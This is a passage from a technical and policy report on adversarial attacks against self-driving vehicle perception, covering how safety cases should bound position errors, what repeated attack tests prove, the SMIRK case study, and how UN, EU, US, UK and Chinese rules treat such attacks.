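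The opposing argument is that all the vehicles in a fleet run the same model and so share its weaknesses. A trick that fools one human driver may not fool the next, but a trick that fools one robotaxi could fool thousands running the same software. If a poster caused a dangerous error in 1% of approaches and 500 robotaxis passed it each day, it would cause about five dangerous errors a day. Anyone with the image file could also print more copies.

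The Duke University researchers who developed the frustum attack made a similar distinction. According to Butcher, they warned that hackers could attack many vehicles at once if they found a way to create false lidar points without a physical laser. The researchers also expected differences between manufacturers' software to stop one cyberattack from affecting every make. Those differences help a country with many makes of vehicle more than a city where one company runs nearly all the robotaxis.

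Both arguments are sound. Rarity lowers the expected number of attacks, but a shared model raises the number of vehicles that each successful attack can affect, so a safety case should estimate the two numbers separately. It should also estimate how quickly the operator could recognise a repeated error at one location and route the whole fleet around it.

### A worked claim: the error stays below the planner's margin

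To set a limit on position error, start with how the planner brakes. Suppose it brakes at a = 4 m/s², takes t = 0.3 seconds to react and aims to stop s = 3 m behind a stationary car. At speed v, it starts to react when the reported gap is

vt + v²/(2a) + s

At 50 km/h this is 31.3 m. If the reported gap is always e metres too large, the vehicle stops 3 − e metres behind the car, so any error above 3 m causes a collision.

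The limit is higher if something other than the false distance, such as a separate emergency brake, triggers full braking A as soon as the planner reacts. The vehicle can then tolerate an error of

s + (v²/2)(1/a − 1/A)

The table uses A = 8 m/s².

| Speed | Reported gap when the planner reacts | Limit with planned braking | Limit if full braking is triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 14.2 m | 3 m | 7.3 m |
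| 50 km/h | 31.3 m | 3 m | 15.1 m |
| 80 km/h | 71.4 m | 3 m | 33.9 m |
| 100 km/h | 107.8 m | 3 m | 51.2 m |

The generous limits in the last column hold only if the emergency brake has a correct distance and the road is dry. If a wet road allows only 5 m/s², the limit at 50 km/h falls from 15.1 to 7.8 m. The developer should use the 3 m limit unless it has strong evidence for the emergency brake.

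At 50 km/h, a 3 m error is about 11% of the true distance. For a camera with a focal length of 1,250 pixels, that corresponds to an error of about six pixels in the height of a car 1.5 m tall. At 100 km/h, the same 3 m error is 3% of the distance, or about half a pixel. A camera that judges distance from height would struggle to meet the limit at 100 km/h even without an attacker, so the claim below covers only speeds up to 50 km/h.

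The claim is that on dry city streets at up to 50 km/h, nobody outside the vehicle can make it overestimate the distance to a stationary car in its lane by more than 3 m at the moment when it should start braking. Errors in the same direction add up, so the developer could divide the 3 m into 1 m for ordinary error and 2 m for the effect of an attack.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Rebuttal to answer |
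|---|---|---|
| 3 m is the correct limit | Braking and reaction times measured on a track | Worn tyres or a heavier load lengthen the stop |
| Ordinary error stays below 1 m | Recorded drives and track runs with a reference position | Unusual vehicles are missing from the data |
| Attacks add less than 2 m after sensor fusion | Digital searches, printed objects and laser tests against the current defences | A longer search or a new attack does better |
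| The tracker doesn't let small errors build up | Tests with errors that grow from frame to frame | The attacker changes the error more slowly |
| The results apply to vehicles in service | Records of software and sensors, with tests repeated after updates | Some vehicles have an older lidar or a scratched lens |

The reference position is comparatively easy to measure. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that test tracks can locate a vehicle to within 1 cm by combining inertial sensors with corrected satellite positioning.

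Published attack results can't fill in the third row. The printed patch that shifted a real car's estimated position by 7.8 m worked at a distance of 7 to 10 m, but at 50 km/h the vehicle has to start braking when the car is almost 30 m away. Ordinary roadside objects caused median errors of about 3 m at 40 m, enough to use up the whole allowance, but that test used a camera-only research network. Tests of fusion show that lidar preserves most of a detector's score under attack, but they don't report the remaining error in metres, so the developer has to measure it.

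The claim also leaves out hidden cars, false cars and moving cars. Each needs its own claim, because a vehicle could meet the 3 m limit for every car it detects and still fail to detect another.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose a tester tries an attack 300 times and it never succeeds. If its true success rate were p, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. After n trials without a success, the limit is roughly 3/n. If one of the 300 attacks had succeeded, the limit would be about 1.6%.

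The calculation assumes the trials are independent and randomly drawn from the conditions the claim covers. Three hundred frames from one approach to one car count as little more than a single trial. The bigger problem is that an attacker doesn't choose conditions at random.

If a junction has 1,000 possible positions for a bin, and one of them always makes the vehicle misjudge where a car is, a tester who picks positions at random has a 74% chance of missing it in 300 trials. The resulting 1% limit is correct, since a random position succeeds only 0.1% of the time, but an attacker who finds the dangerous position succeeds every time.

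A better test separates what the attacker controls from what they don't. The tester searches as hard as possible for the worst pattern, position and timing, then holds these constant and repeats the attack under randomly chosen light, traffic and approach speeds. If the attack fails in every one of 300 trials, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that this particular attack works in less than about 1% of approaches. If the tester does this for 20 attacks and wants 95% confidence that all 20 limits hold, each limit rises to about 2%.

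Repeating a test any number of times can't show that no stronger attack exists. The safety case has to support that claim with other evidence, such as how long the search ran, what access the testers had and whether an independent team found a stronger attack. A certificate for small changes across the whole image can rule out stronger attacks of that kind, but it doesn't cover a printed patch, which needs a different kind of certificate.

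### SMIRK, a published safety case

Developers rarely publish complete safety cases. Borg and colleagues wrote one for SMIRK, an open-source emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. Radar detects an object ahead, and a neural network uses the camera image to determine whether it is a pedestrian. A second network, part of a "safety cage", rejects images that look too different from the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone.

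The intended conditions were very simple: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who had to be upright. Even so, the AMLAS method required 34 separate documents, data sets and other items. Engineers who hadn't developed the model tested it on about 209,000 images and got these results for the complete component.

| Requirement | Limit | Result |
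|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians recognised within 80 m | At least 93% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.015% |
| Position error within 80 m | At most 50 cm | 12.8 cm at worst |

SMIRK then braked immediately in all 25 planned scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 m ahead.

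SMIRK's position error of 12.8 cm is probably mostly sideways error. Its camera network produces two-dimensional boxes in the image and no distances. With that camera, a one-pixel error in the height of a pedestrian 80 m away would shift a distance estimate by about 4 m, so estimating distance to within 12.8 cm would require measuring height to about 0.03 pixels. A sideways error of 12.8 cm at that distance is about 1.4 pixels, which is plausible. The result therefore couldn't support the 3 m claim above, although both concern "position error".

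Borg and colleagues gave security a low priority because they considered it outside SOTIF, and left adversarial attacks to future studies. This omission matters because of how the safety cage works. Within 80 m, the cage cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Once the cage has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps ignoring it, whatever later images show. An attacker might therefore need to make a pedestrian look unfamiliar for only one frame. Nobody has reported testing this, but it is a clear defeater that the safety case doesn't address.

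### What developers publish

BMW has published the method behind its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver having to watch the road. Werling and colleagues, who include a BMW engineer, estimate the failure rates of individual components and combine them in simulations. This takes far less data than measuring the whole vehicle's failure rate on the road.

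In one simplified example, a vehicle brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. The method allows for the limited data by estimating their miss rates as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 1 in 91,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole vehicle would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure.

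An attacker could break the assumption of independence. If one encounter in 10,000 involved an object or device that defeated two sensors at once, the combined failure rate would rise tenfold, to about 1 in 9,000. Nearly all of the risk would then come from an event that tests of individual sensors can't reveal. A safety case that relies on this kind of voting therefore needs separate evidence from tests that attack several sensors at once.

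In *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), Waymo describes its general approach to deciding that no unreasonable risk remains. Wayve, a British company that develops end-to-end driving software, contributed to Chen and colleagues' framework, which divides the safety case into requirements, testing and the period after release. The framework examines each phase under six headings: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. Chen and colleagues argue that following standards isn't enough to justify an end-to-end system, because no proven standards exist for such new technology.

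These publications let outsiders examine a developer's reasoning but not check its results. BMW's examples, for instance, use simplified numbers, so nobody can use them to work out how far an attack could shift the real system's estimate of a car's position.

### Criticisms of safety cases

Critics say developers often write a safety case at the end of a project to justify decisions they have already made. By then, a serious gap is expensive to fix. Chen and colleagues also note that a tidy diagram shows the structure of an argument but not whether its evidence is good, and that maintaining a large case by hand takes a lot of time and money.

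Confirmation bias is a deeper problem, because a team that sets out to show that its vehicle is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. SMIRK's safety case contains a discrepancy that such a team could easily overlook. Under one requirement, the system may miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the results table sets the limit at 3%. The complete component failed in 2.3% of sequences, and Borg and colleagues count the requirement as met. The discrepancy may be a slip, but it remained despite formal inspections and independent testing. Outsiders can spot it only because they published both numbers.

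Supporters of Assurance 2.0 reply that teams should build the case during development and actively look for defeaters. Software can help keep the evidence up to date. This answers the complaint about late paperwork well but only partly addresses bias, because the same team may choose which defeaters to list. Developers can reduce this bias by paying a separate group to try to disprove the claims and by recording the pass limits before testing starts.

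Assurance 2.0 also aims for a level of confidence that no credible new information would overturn, a very high standard for claims about attacks. For example, a safety case that relied on the 2023 tests of a fingerprinted lidar would have needed revising when a later attack defeated the same model in the laboratory. For each claim about attacks, the developer should therefore record the date of the evidence, name someone responsible for following new research, and specify when the vehicles must slow down or stop operating until the tests have been repeated.

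## What the law requires before deployment

UN rules adopted in June 2026 require a safety case for a vehicle, and in countries that approve vehicles before sale, an authority will review it. US federal law doesn't require a safety case. None of the requirements described here explicitly includes a test in which someone tries to shift the detected position of a car, so any legal duty to run such tests has to come from broader rules on detecting road users, limiting risk and preventing cyberattacks.

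### Two UN instruments and a misleading start date

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules, WP.29, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. Both apply to vehicles that perform the whole driving task. They don't cover driver-assistance systems, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

The two instruments exist because countries check vehicles in different ways. Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Most of these countries test and approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. The GTR belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

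The United Nations (2026) formal notice for Regulation 185, dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth do, the regulation will enter into force when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. It won't apply on that date in countries that object or ask to start later. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* wrongly reported that the regulation would probably enter into force in about a month.

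The GTR works differently. The vote in June established it, but each country still has to decide how much of it to write into national law, as *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains.

### What the UN rules ask of a manufacturer

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the draft GTR that went to the vote. The draft requires a manufacturer to run a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and controlling risks from development until after deployment. Independent auditors check these procedures regularly. The manufacturer must also write a safety case showing that its ADS is free from unreasonable risk.

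Evidence for the safety case comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the manufacturer has to show that its simulations are credible. Credibility is hard to show for simulated attacks, because simulated and physical results can differ, as they did in the projected-light tests. To use simulation as evidence that a vehicle withstands attacks, a developer would have to repeat some of the simulated attacks physically and compare the position errors.

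After deployment, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, investigate safety problems and report them to the authorities. The vehicle must also store data about how the ADS performed.

Under the draft, the ADS "shall detect and respond to objects and events" relevant to driving, and the vehicle's driving must not cause a collision. A vehicle that hits a stopped car because it judged the car to be 10 m farther away than it was would presumably break both rules, whatever caused the error. But Sidley notes that the draft sets no numerical performance limits, so the manufacturer has to set any limit such as the 3 m in the earlier worked claim.

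The draft is less clear about misuse and attack. NHTSA's list of the draft's main provisions includes safe interaction between the ADS and its users, but a person who puts a poster on the road isn't a user, and the list has no separate heading for attacks on perception. A manufacturer can still include these attacks in the safety case as a source of unreasonable risk, and an authority can ask why a safety case omits them.

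### The November guidance and who reviews the case

WP.29 received a guidance document in November 2026 that is meant to help manufacturers and authorities apply both instruments consistently. The summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists advice on safety cases, test environments and monitoring after deployment, but doesn't mention adversarial testing.

The guidance isn't final. WP.29 could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The May draft described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) was written to explain existing duties without adding new ones, so if the regulation doesn't require an attack test, the guidance can recommend one but can't make it compulsory.

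Much therefore depends on the authority that reviews the safety case. The meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) show that Regulation 185 relies more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks. Sidley adds that authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests. An authority with the right experts could ask a manufacturer to attack its own detector and report the largest position error that results.

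Other countries may have to rely on that authority's judgement. When Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's competence also applied to authorities that accept an approval from abroad, the UK representative replied that they applied only to the authority that grants it. If the granting authority never asks about attacks, a vehicle could enter several countries without any authority having asked about them.

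### When monitoring relies on the attacked sensor

In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on indicators that could warn of danger before a crash. It tested them on US driving data containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

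These indicators may fail under attack if the vehicle calculates them from its own false distances. Suppose a vehicle is approaching a stopped car 20 m away at 10 m/s. The true time to collision is two seconds, but if an attack makes the car appear 30 m away, the vehicle records three. To detect attacks through monitoring, a manufacturer needs a distance measurement that the attack doesn't affect, or stored sensor data that it can reanalyse later.

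Changes to the UN rules are already under discussion. A Commission paper on the next phase lists ways to test whether a safety case is suitable, and attack tests would fit well there. Japan has proposed looking separately at end-to-end systems because their decisions are hard to trace and reproduce. That difficulty would also make it harder to recognise an attack after a crash.

### Does cybersecurity law cover a poster?

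UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks and test their protections before approval. Its requirements closely match those of ISO/SAE 21434, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. The regulation clearly covers attacks in which someone breaks into a vehicle's network and delays its camera data, but it is less clear whether it covers attacks by someone who never touches the vehicle.

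The regulation arguably covers adversarial attacks on sensors. Annex 5 lists threats that manufacturers must consider, including manipulation of the information a sensor collects. Its example is a magnet that interferes with a sensor on the gearbox. A laser that floods a lidar with false pulses does something similar from further away. Manufacturers must also assess any relevant risk that isn't on the list.

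The argument is weaker for a printed poster or a bin beside the road. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. When a poster fools a detector, the camera records the scene correctly and every component works as designed. A security team could reasonably conclude that the error is the safety team's responsibility.

In September 2026, a UN working group approved a supplement that clarifies the scope of Regulation 155. Developers should check whether it makes clear if the regulation covers attacks through the scene. Until they know, it is safer to include these attacks in both the cybersecurity assessment and the safety case.

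The same uncertainty affects reporting. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to make manufacturers report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit, one of the vehicle's onboard computers. A successful poster attack might not count as such a threat, because the computer would be processing a genuine image.

### The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles

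The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets the EU's own approval rules for vehicles that operate in a set area, travel a fixed route between two hubs or park themselves. The manufacturer has to document why its ADS is free from unreasonable risk, which is much the same as making a safety case, and a national approval authority or its technical service assesses the evidence.

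The performance requirements include detecting and responding to vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and debris. They also include "operational safety", which covers risks that arise without a fault. The examples in the definition are false and missed detections, fog, shadows, sunlight and reasonably foreseeable misuse by occupants or other road users.

The definition's examples include false detections, which creation attacks cause, and missed detections, which hiding attacks cause. They don't include a car detected in the wrong place, but the examples aren't exhaustive, and such an error is clearly a weakness in how the system works. It is less clear whether a deliberate attack is "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The term probably covers someone who leaves a ladder beside the road, but it may not cover an attacker who calculates where to put the ladder.

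The risk from rare attacks could also go unnoticed under the definition of unreasonable risk, which compares the vehicle's overall risk with that of a human-driven vehicle in a similar service. Suppose human drivers have ten serious crashes over a certain distance and the automated vehicle has four. If attacks caused five more, the automated vehicle's total of nine would still be lower. A developer should report the risk from attacks separately, because it could rise suddenly if someone published a pattern that worked.

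Manufacturers can limit the conditions in which a vehicle operates, but the vehicle must recognise when it is outside them. If it isn't designed for snow, for example, it has to notice the snow and stop safely. This makes adversarial objects hard to exclude from the operating conditions, because a vehicle that could recognise them reliably would already have a good defence.

The rules for stopping safely also affect defences against lidar flooding. In most cases, the vehicle should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² during a safety stop. Stopping from 60 km/h at that rate takes about 35 m. In the road tests described earlier, flooding hid a pedestrian until the car was 20 m away, so a vehicle that relied on such a stop would have to detect the flooding well before the pedestrian reappeared. The regulation allows harder braking after a severe failure, and emergency braking for a detected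 collision risk is a separate requirement.

The EU requires the vehicle to record events such as emergency manoeuvres and collisions, with the reason, time, location and software version. These records could expose a poster that makes vehicles detect a car that isn't there, because several vehicles would brake hard at the same spot. They are less useful when an attack hides or displaces a real car, since the vehicle may have no event to record until it brakes late or crashes. The required data don't include the detector's estimate of the other car's position.

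The regulation requires protection from "unauthorised access" under Regulation 155, but an attacker with a poster or a roadside laser doesn't need access to the vehicle.

### Parking first, then larger fleets

The EU has so far limited most types of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 registrations each a year, under the scheme described in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The Commission has started to lift this limit for automated valet parking, where the vehicle moves at no more than 30 km/h.

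The parking rules include unusually specific tests. The vehicle must stop for the smallest road user that the system can detect, including one placed in its path behind a curve or near the top or bottom of a ramp. However, the manufacturer specifies that minimum size, and the tests use ordinary objects rather than ones designed to fool the detector.

The authority can require additional test conditions and decides what counts as a pass. It could therefore ask for a test with a patterned object or an altered dummy without waiting for a new law. The rules also require manufacturers to secure any outside information that the parking system relies on. This requirement would cover false data from sensors in a car park, which is a similar problem to the attacks on data shared between vehicles.

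### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act is the only law discussed here that names adversarial examples. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. It also requires developers, where appropriate, to take measures against inputs designed to make a model make a mistake.

But Article 15 doesn't apply directly to self-driving vehicles, because the Act leaves them to the EU's existing vehicle laws. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future rules for AI safety components in vehicles. A manufacturer therefore doesn't breach Article 15 if an adversarial poster fools its detector, but a future vehicle regulation could include a binding test for that weakness.

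This hasn't happened yet. The Commission's March 2026 amendment came before the AI Act's original general start date of August 2026. In the introduction, the Commission attributes the changes to progress in parking technology and UN rules, and doesn't mention the AI Act. The next amendment will better show how seriously the Commission takes adversarial testing.

### Self-certification in the United States

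US manufacturers don't need federal approval before they sell a vehicle that meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. They certify that it complies, and NHTSA can investigate or seek a recall if something goes wrong. No federal standard yet sets performance requirements for an ADS. The United States voted for the GTR, but the vote didn't change US law, and Sidley says the country "almost certainly will not" copy the text into its regulations.

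NHTSA began work on ADS performance requirements in March 2026. According to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), these requirements would have to be objective, and manufacturers would need a test procedure to check their own compliance.

A test with a fixed poster is easier to repeat than an open-ended search for the poster that best fools the detector. A regulator could specify the poster's pattern, size, position and lighting, and two laboratories should get similar results. But manufacturers could train their detectors to ignore that poster and remain vulnerable to others. An open-ended search is more realistic, but its result depends on the testers' skill. As a compromise, the regulator could specify the search method and computing budget, then have an independent laboratory create new patterns for each vehicle. The search method would still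 need updating as attacks improved.

The interim guidance that NHTSA published for comment in 2026 helps manufacturers apply for exemptions for vehicles that don't meet all the existing standards, which may include those without a steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA can attach conditions to an exemption and change them as the vehicle's abilities develop. For example, it could initially limit the vehicle to a small area and low speeds.

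The level of federal review therefore depends partly on features that have little to do with perception. A robotaxi without a steering wheel may need an exemption, while one based on an ordinary car may not, even if both use the same detector and the same poster fools both. NHTSA is also updating several standards so that vehicles without manual controls can comply more easily, which could mean that fewer vehicles need exemptions and go through this review.

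Separately, NHTSA plans to update its voluntary guidance on automated driving, and the comment period runs until July 2027. The proposed topics include safety cases and advanced test methods. Adversarial tests would fit under either, but manufacturers could ignore the guidance because it is voluntary.

Most federal oversight therefore happens after deployment. NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving an ADS between June and December 2025. Its follow-up on crash reports, including those about driver-assistance systems, contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls by July 2026. However, an attack that causes a near miss may produce no crash report.

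### Should developers have to submit the safety case?

Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390) in February 2026. According to Sidley, the bill would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aims to replace differing state rules with a federal framework. It also has a safety-case clause, but the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objects that companies wouldn't have to submit their safety cases to the government. If the current Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

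The objection is especially strong for attacks. If a company ignores a common hazard such as low sun, crashes may reveal the omission within months, but if it ignores printed patches, there may be no sign of a problem until someone uses one, perhaps against many vehicles at once. A regulator who reads the safety case can spot the missing test before that happens.

Companies have reason to be cautious. A full safety case may contain trade secrets, and an attacker could learn from its results which objects or positions work best. It also goes out of date when the software changes. Under self-certification, a government review could give the public the false impression that NHTSA had approved the vehicle.

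NHTSA already has ways to deal with some of these concerns. When companies comment on its proposals, they can send the agency a confidential version and publish a redacted one. Its new exemption process also lets it change a vehicle's operating conditions over time, so it doesn't have to rely on a single decision made at launch. Similar procedures could work for safety cases, but the agency would still need people who could judge the attack tests.

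A limited requirement might provide most of the benefit. Companies could submit the claims, the attacks tested, the largest position errors and the date of each test, and keep the attack patterns and model details available for inspection. NHTSA could then ask for the full evidence if a result looked weak or a major attack was missing.

### The UK and China

Britain is a member of the 1958 agreement and supported Regulation 185, so its approval authority will be able to use the new UN rules once they take effect. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires government authorisation before a vehicle can legally drive itself. The Act's safety principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. The Act leaves the technical evidence to more detailed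 rules, and any requirement for adversarial testing would probably appear there.

China also supported the UN rules. At a UN meeting in January 2026, its representative said that the country's national regulation was based on the draft GTR but added more detailed provisions, which the meeting record doesn't describe. A manufacturer preparing for China can use the GTR as a starting point, but can't assume that the same safety case will be enough.

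| Rule or country | Safety case required? | Who sees it? | Adversarial testing named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Yes, from about 30 January 2027 | The authority that grants approval | Not in the published summaries |
| GTR 26 | Yes, where a country adopts that part | Depends on national law | Not in the published summaries |
| UN Regulation 155 | No, but a cybersecurity risk assessment is | Approval authority | Security tests, but none specific to object detection |
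| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Similar documentation | Approval authority or its technical service | Not in the performance requirements |
| EU AI Act | No direct requirement for vehicles | Not applicable | Names adversarial examples, but only guides future vehicle rules |
| United States | No; H.R. 7390 has a safety-case clause | No general duty to submit one | No federal requirement |
| United Kingdom | Under Regulation 185; the 2024 Act leaves the evidence to detailed rules | Approval or authorisation authority | Not in the 2024 Act |
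| China | National rule builds on the GTR draft | Depends on the national rule | Not mentioned in the UN meeting record |
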